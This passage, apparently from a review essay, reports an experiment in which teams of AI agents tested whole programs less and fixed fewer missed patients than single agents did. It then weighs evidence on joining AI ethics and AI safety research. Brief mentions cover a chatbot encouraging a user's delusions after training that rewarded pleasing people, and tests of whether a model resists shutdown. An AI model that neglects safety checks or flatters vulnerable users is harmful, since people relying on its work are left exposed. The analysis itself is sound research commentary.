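Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest shortfall on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator would not have learned how a team would behave by testing the model as a single agent or by testing the team on the wrong task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the program. They tested the whole program less often, noticed fewer missed patients and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. When the researchers controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference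 fell to 4 points.

The researchers observed these three behaviours rather than assigning them, so that percentage does not prove cause. They did assign the arrangements at random, so the overall effect of working in a team is causal. On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference, and that figure was statistically uncertain. The researchers chose both tasks because earlier work had found gaps in them, and they tested only Claude models, so the results do not show how common such gaps are.

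Still, the experiment is good evidence that the same model can do more or less harm depending on its setting. A developer can test for this before customers use a product by assembling a team of agents in a laboratory, as Srinivasan and colleagues did, but no developer can try every team that customers might build. The most reliable remedy in the experiment was to organise the team so that one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

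## Should AI ethics and AI safety be joined?

People who want AI ethics and AI safety to work together will find a lot to like in the taxonomy. Weidinger and colleagues aimed to structure discussion of both subjects and collected risks from the literature of both. Their group also included people able to work in either field.

Some of the co-authors later worked on both AI ethics and AI safety. In 2024 Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-wrote a paper on epistemic injustice in generative AI, a typical AI ethics subject, and was one of many authors on another about the alignment and safety of language models. That year Iason Gabriel, Lisa Anne Hendricks and Zac Kenton worked together on *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, which covers both misalignment and social harms. The co-authors are therefore better evidence that one person can work in both fields than that people from opposing camps once agreed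 on a list of risks.

Most people who argue about whether to join AI ethics and AI safety do not discuss the taxonomy, so their arguments apply to it only by implication. The main exception is a study that Kasirzadeh co-wrote, which uses the taxonomy.

### How far apart the fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, which they gathered from peer-reviewed literature, 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They used all six areas of the 2021 report as the main headings for risks discussed in ethics papers, and drew up a separate list for safety that included "adversarial attacks" and "lack of control enforcement". Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the taxonomy, thus used it for ethics alone, although the original group had wanted it to serve both subjects.

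Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also widened the taxonomy's sixth area to include the abuse of data workers, waste from hardware manufacturing and the energy used in training. Weidinger et al. had left out these upstream harms. Although the taxonomy presents its six areas side by side, the amount of research on each varies widely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's published counts add up to about 2,000 labels for discrimination, exclusion and toxicity, but only 33 for malicious uses.

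Their main question was how papers in each field treat the other. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the two fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The model scored all of the 3,555 papers except 19 whose full text was not available online.

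| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

In critical bridging, researchers state where the fields disagree and look for problems they can still work on together. In radical confrontation, they try to discredit the other side. The definition of coexistence is less clear, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as an appearance of unity "without substantive integration" but require a paper to have a high integration score to be classified that way.

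The authors checked the model's scores on 272 papers, including all 172 that it had at first placed outside disengagement. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The authors then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair is the better test, because the authors had seen the model's answers by the second round. The counts for the three rare modes are therefore approximate.

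The 95.4% figure also suggests more hostility than it shows. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage with the tensions, but their scoring cannot detect whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper on a statistical measure of fairness that never mentions AI safety gets the same label as one whose authors avoid the subject on purpose. Most papers in any specialised field ignore most neighbouring fields. The papers that do engage are more telling, because they differ between the two fields. About 1.5% of ethics papers confront the other field, compared with 0.3% of safety papers, while safety papers are somewhat more likely to bridge the two.

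Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of them. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The figure remained significant when they compared it with randomised networks to account for collaborations that would fall within one field by chance.

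Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of these authors as having a mixed record, but the 83.1% figure doesn't show this group. The figure matches what their separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) would give if there were only two groups, which suggests that they either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side.

Roytburg and Miller also report in their abstract that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links between the fields, but their results table measures authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So a few people do connect much of the network, but this would be almost as true if the two camps did not exist. A better sign of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs are linked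 within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This gap is real but moderate. Co-authorship also misses people who use each other's work without writing together.

### Reasons to work together

The best practical reason for joint work is that a remedy for one risk can make another worse. Weidinger and colleagues noted in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech can make a model perform worse for marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite this finding when they call for systematic study of how the two fields' safeguards interact. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared test in which a model must resist jailbreaking (prompts designed to get past its safeguards) and treat groups of people fairly at the same time. A team that tested only for resistance to jailbreaking might not notice that it had made the model less fair.

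Ethics and safety researchers also share some doubts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed the 163 papers outside disengagement and found that about three-quarters of those from each field dealt with whether the evidence for safety claims is good enough. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers found that a probe meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true might be detecting the word "not". These problems are much the same, so there seems to be little reason for the two fields to work on them separately.

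Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, call the opposition between the AI ethics and AI safety communities a false binary. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) traces the perceived conflict to the idea that the fields compete for a fixed amount of attention and resources, and proposes that they join forces against accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. A common opponent may be enough for a political alliance, but it doesn't give researchers a shared method.

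### Can social harms add up to catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a more ambitious argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. People usually imagine it as decisive, meaning that a single event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal. Kasirzadeh proposes that it could also be accumulative. Smaller disruptions would weaken the economy, politics and public trust over years, until a shock that a healthy society could have absorbed caused a permanent collapse.

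The argument relies on systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to connected parts. Feedback then amplifies it, as when an automated trading error sets off further automated trades. The whole system changes abruptly once the disturbance passes some threshold.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments facing crises at home cannot easily organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

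Kasirzadeh draws on the taxonomy in three ways. The 2022 paper is one of the sources for the social risks used in the scenario. Kasirzadeh cites the 2021 report as an example of separating existential risks from ethical and social ones, a habit Kasirzadeh wants to end. Kasirzadeh also mentions the report among the earlier classifications that policy frameworks resemble, then warns that separate lists leave gaps in which risks can build up unnoticed.

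If the argument is right, work on disinformation or job losses is also work on existential risk, and the fields have less reason to compete. But the scenario shows only that such a path is conceivable. Kasirzadeh gives no probability for it and says researchers still need ways to identify the thresholds and calculate how risks combine. The path also depends on more than the harms on Weidinger et al.'s list. By 2040 in the scenario, networks of hijacked devices have become agentic and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.

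One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh responds that the modern world is closely connected. COVID-19, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This example supports the claim that shocks travel fast, but it gives less support to the claim that collapse would be permanent, since economies recovered.

This basis for unity also has a drawback for AI ethics. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. If researchers judged social harms by how much they contribute to collapse, an unfair decision about one person's loan would matter very little. Most people who study discrimination think it matters because of what it does to the person it harms.

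### The distraction argument

AI ethicists' best-known objection to an alliance is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms. The objection reached a wide audience in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter urging AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support.

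The paper's four authors objected on 31 March. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In the Distributed AI Research Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they trace the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and call for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," said Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

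They were criticizing the letter, not the taxonomy. The complaint about imagined digital minds would not apply to the taxonomy anyway, because Weidinger et al. left superintelligence off their list.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break down the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics say, for instance, that such talk increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent. For these effects to support the critics' conclusion, they have to occur, the talk has to cause them, and they have to draw effort away from addressing present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt several of these steps, arguing that executives were probably already prominent because of their power and resources, and that regulating present harms may also reduce existential risk. They accept, however,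 that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

One easily tested version of the claim is that people who hear about catastrophe worry less about everyday harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants in three treatment groups saw five news headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, depending on the group, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much impact they would have.

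As expected, the existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows their effect on views of immediate harms, where a negative number would indicate distraction. The last column corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
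|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The only sign of distraction is the lower impact rating in the second experiment, which was just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points for the effect in the third experiment, so a small distracting effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely. In all groups, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

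This is good evidence against the idea that alarming news makes the public indifferent to present harms, at least after one brief exposure. But in Roytburg and Miller's account, critics who talk about distraction are often worried about talent and funding as well as attention. A participant can rate every risk as very worrying, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and the agendas of institutions.

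There is little evidence on funding. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Future of Life Institute received about €3.5 million from the Musk Foundation in 2021, more than from any other listed donor. The Musk Foundation therefore helped fund one side of the argument, but to show that this distracted from present harms, someone would also need evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to work on them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their study, although they think it may be among the main causes of confrontation.

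### Different methods

Some doubts come from the safety side. Roytburg and Miller describe a "Scoping Argument" that AI ethics produces recommendations engineers cannot easily carry out. For example, engineers cannot tell from a call for justice or inclusivity which part of a model to change.

This argument is unfair as a description of the whole field. Measures of group, individual or procedural fairness are among the most common remedies in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, with 370 labels, and studies of the trade-off between fairness and performance have 257. The argument fits better at the border between the fields. Papers that engage with the other field or integrate its concerns mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but propose fairness methods less often, though the individual differences are not statistically significant. Some of the difficulty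 also lies outside engineering. Weidinger and colleagues listed the question of when a model is "fair enough" as an open problem in their 2021 report. An engineer can measure the gap in error rates between two groups, but even with a more technical ethics, someone would still have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

Both fields could also lose something by merging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that participatory methods, in which affected people help to shape a system, were almost absent from safety research. Safety researchers have methods for tracing computations inside a model that few ethics researchers use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that forcing the fields together could dilute such separate lines of work, and add that confrontation can be useful when it exposes whose evidence a field takes seriously. They recommend connecting the fields on particular problems, and leave open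 whether the communities or their worldviews could or should come together.

On present evidence, collaboration between AI ethics and AI safety seems justified, but a full merger does not. Weak evaluations and conflicts between safeguards give researchers specific reasons to work together. None of the studies compares a merged field with two separate ones that cooperate, so the case for a full merger is mostly speculative.

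### What one list can do

A shared list can still help, because it shows people risks from outside their own field. The AI Risk Repository did this by adding a domain for AI system safety to the taxonomy's categories. But people can list misalignment and discrimination together without deciding which to deal with first. A funder with money for only one project will get no help choosing between an audit of a hiring program and a test of whether a model resists being shut down, because Weidinger et al. do not rate severity and the Repository does not capture it.

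The two fields are harder to join when they disagree about causes. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social systems that reproduce old inequities. If a chatbot encourages a user's delusions, a safety researcher might blame training that rewarded the model for pleasing people, and change the training. An ethics researcher might blame the company for releasing the product to vulnerable people without protections, and want the company held liable. Both may be right, but they would spend their time and money on different remedies.

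Weidinger and colleagues discussed where each risk originates, from training data to product design, and warned that a risk's origin is an imperfect guide to its remedy. They did not discuss how the two fields' explanations might conflict, and they left most of misalignment to the companion paper by Kenton and colleagues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give this kind of division, with one group working on fairness and another on alignment, as an example of compartmentalised coexistence. The taxonomy fits that description better than it fits critical bridging, even though some of the same people worked on both the taxonomy and the companion paper.
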